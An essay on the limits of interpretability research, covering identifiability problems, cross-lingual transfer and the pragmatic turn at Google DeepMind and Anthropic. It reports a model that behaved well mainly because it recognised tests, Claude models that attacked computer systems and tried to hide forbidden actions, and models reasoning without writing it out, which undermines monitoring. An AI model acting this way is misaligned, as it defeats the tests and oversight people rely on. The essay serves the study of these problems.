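In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

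The same arithmetic applies to the search for toxicity neurons in mGPT. If each of its 196,608 neurons had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a test by accident, about 197 would pass even if none were related to toxicity. Li and colleagues also found that changing the activity of the neurons they identified reduced toxicity, which is stronger evidence than a search alone.

Interventions can't always settle which explanation is correct, though. Suppose that either of two attention heads, A or B, supplies enough information on its own for a model to name the right person. A researcher who looks for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the answer could report either head, and both reports would pass the test. Méloux and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity an identifiability problem. Running the test on more prompts won't help if both heads always pass it.

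The experiments on unequal performance between languages raised similar doubts. Sun and colleagues also improved performance by retraining supposedly unimportant attention heads, and Song and colleagues also improved it in one language by strengthening random features. The success of the main interventions is therefore not enough to show that the proposed explanations are correct.

An explanation of what a neuron does can last for years before someone offers a better one. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, but Cammarata now argues that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Its response to cats and cars fits either explanation, so a useful test would be to show the network V shapes that aren't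 part of a cat or a car.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like a number that a statistician infers from a sample. Researchers would state which alternatives they are considering, test the explanation against them and report how uncertain they are. Dumas and colleagues did something close to this with their averaging test, but they tested only one alternative, that the model has a separate translation route for every pair of languages. Other researchers compared their chosen neurons or directions with random ones in the same model. They could also run the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model to see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation.

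How much it matters that several explanations fit depends on how they will be used. A monitor that only reads the name the model is about to give could use either head. But a researcher who tried to stop the behaviour by removing head A would fail, because head B would still supply the answer.

### What a finished model leaves out about its training

DragonGod thought there was only one natural way for instruction following to generalise. To test such a claim, researchers need to know what other models training could have produced. A complete circuit for answering German requests would describe only the model that training did produce. It would not show how close training came to producing a model that treats German as outside its instructions, or what change in the data would have produced one.

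Following a model through training reveals some of the missing history. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to new cases that are close to ones it already responds to. A neuron could conceivably come to respond to the same idiom in two languages this way. He thinks why the two idioms share a neuron is much more important than whether to count them as one job.

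A record of the steps doesn't settle that question either, because a shortage of space could produce the same sequence as the benefit of learning from text in both languages. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an image network, that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones divided the same category among several neurons. If language models worked the same way, we might expect some neurons that respond to a concept in every language to split into separate ones for each language as the model grows. But Anthropic's comparison of two Claude models showed more sharing in the larger one. The measurements are not equivalent, since one concerns neurons in an image network and the other concerns features that overlap between translated texts, but they are a reason not to extend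 the finding about cars to languages.

Researchers also have no accepted theory of how gradient descent produces circuits. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete to survive training, somewhat as organisms do under natural selection, and concludes that defining a circuit is the harder problem. For example, if the parts that recognise a request and the parts that choose the language of the reply are one circuit, English tuning strengthens a circuit that favours English. If they are two circuits, it may strengthen one that serves every language and another that doesn't. The predictions for German differ, so researchers need a way to draw the boundary before they can say which circuit training selected.

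Trott thinks progress will come from learning how a model's design determines its mechanisms. Harrasse and colleagues took a step in this direction by training nine models with language mixes they chose, so they could see what changed. Answering Leike's question also requires varying the instruction tuning and comparing the models' internals, preferably with several random starting points for each recipe. This would be expensive with large models, but the obstacle is money and effort more than what the tools can in principle measure.

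### The move away from complete explanations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the goal of interpretability was something like a highly accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model. Recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field and leads a Google DeepMind team, became more pessimistic. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead" and that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems think.

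Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Nanda's team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for a larger goal. It did not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with time and investment, but thought its own efforts would do more good elsewhere.

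One of its main examples came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real conversation, and subtracted the difference while the model worked. This partly suppressed its recognition of tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to trace the circuit by which the model recognised a test. Because the suppression was partial, the 8% may differ from how often the model would misbehave if it were sure that no one was testing it.

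Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The researchers first tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, which taught them little about whether the tool was useful. They learned more by testing it on tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on a few interpretable features would generalize better to new kinds of data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly wrong.

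A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while turning its internal activity into text has proved more tractable. Anthropic already uses tools that produce such text in monitors for its deployed models, though they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

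Lindsey also gives reasons less related to the difficulty of full explanation. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Relying on what models write has also become riskier. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tool that reads some of a model's unwritten reasoning now may be more useful to a developer than a complete explanation in ten years.

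The new priorities still include basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models, which is close to what Leike wanted from an explanation of instruction following. So the move away from complete explanations doesn't mean the company has dropped his question.

### The case for continuing

Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that it will steer researchers away from the discoveries they most need. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful, especially before they had developed them. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from smaller improvements, and that people who expect these to reduce AI risks have good reason to work on them.

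*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes how pragmatic researchers judge interpretability methods. These methods take extra work, and the researchers compare them with methods that only look at a model's inputs and outputs. The projects that survive are the ones that beat these competitors, whether or not they produced any understanding. An account of how a language model comes to share parts between German and English might not improve any benchmark for years.

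This is a fair description of the incentive, but the experience with sparse autoencoders shows that working without proxy tasks has a drawback too. Researchers can spend months improving a measure such as reconstruction error without learning whether they understand the model any better. Proxy tasks don't have to be about products or immediate safety. For example, researchers could try to predict which languages will benefit from English tuning before anyone tunes the model. The result would be clear, and a correct prediction would also show understanding.

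Others dispute that full understanding is so far off. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the obstacles and how understanding mechanisms could help control and monitor AI systems. Cammarata is more optimistic. He retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the training data and model size the same. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He argues that researchers should study a network's neurons directly and use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations of them.

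If Cammarata is right about language models, the shortage of human hours that Anthropic reported in 2025 may soon matter much less. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. The improvement in InceptionV1 is real, but that network classifies pictures. In language models, Cammarata's evidence is strongest on what neurons respond to, but cross-lingual transfer depends just as much on how neurons work together and how tuning changes them.

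### How much explanation safety needs

One could object that cross-lingual transfer is an unfair test of interpretability, because engineers can predict and control many things without a complete theory of them. A developer who wants a chatbot to work in German can measure how well it does. If it answers in English, a few hundred training examples in another language will often fix the problem, and the developer doesn't need to know which neurons changed.

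In 2023, Leike thought developers might align AI without interpretability, and that interpretability alone would not be enough. He still wanted an explanation of how skills transfer between languages, but did not think AI safety depended on having one.

For German, the objection is largely right. It is weaker where people cannot check the answers, and Leike expected that to become normal. In the same 2023 interview with Filan, he said training on human feedback would not be enough for AI systems far more capable than people, because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. He imagined AI systems doing nearly all alignment research and producing far too much for anyone to inspect. He wanted much more confidence in a superintelligence than a set of tests could provide. He hoped some form of mathematical verification might help, but did not know whether it was possible.

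Interpretability could help in such cases without explaining a whole model. To predict whether a behaviour trained on easy tasks will extend to hard ones, researchers might only need to know whether training changed a signal that both kinds of task produce. For languages, they might only need to know whether tuning in English changes how the model responds to a signal that German requests also produce. This requires much less than finding a complete circuit for following instructions, and researchers can test the prediction by asking the tuned model questions in German.

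Under this objection, interpretability research therefore still has to make good predictions, even if it doesn't have to provide a full mechanism. In the best result so far, Holmström and colleagues found that the mixing of languages inside a model correlates with its accuracy after English tuning, but this correlation doesn't isolate the gain from tuning. By the pragmatists' standard, a stricter test would be to predict from the base model alone how much English tuning will improve instruction following in Swahili or Telugu.
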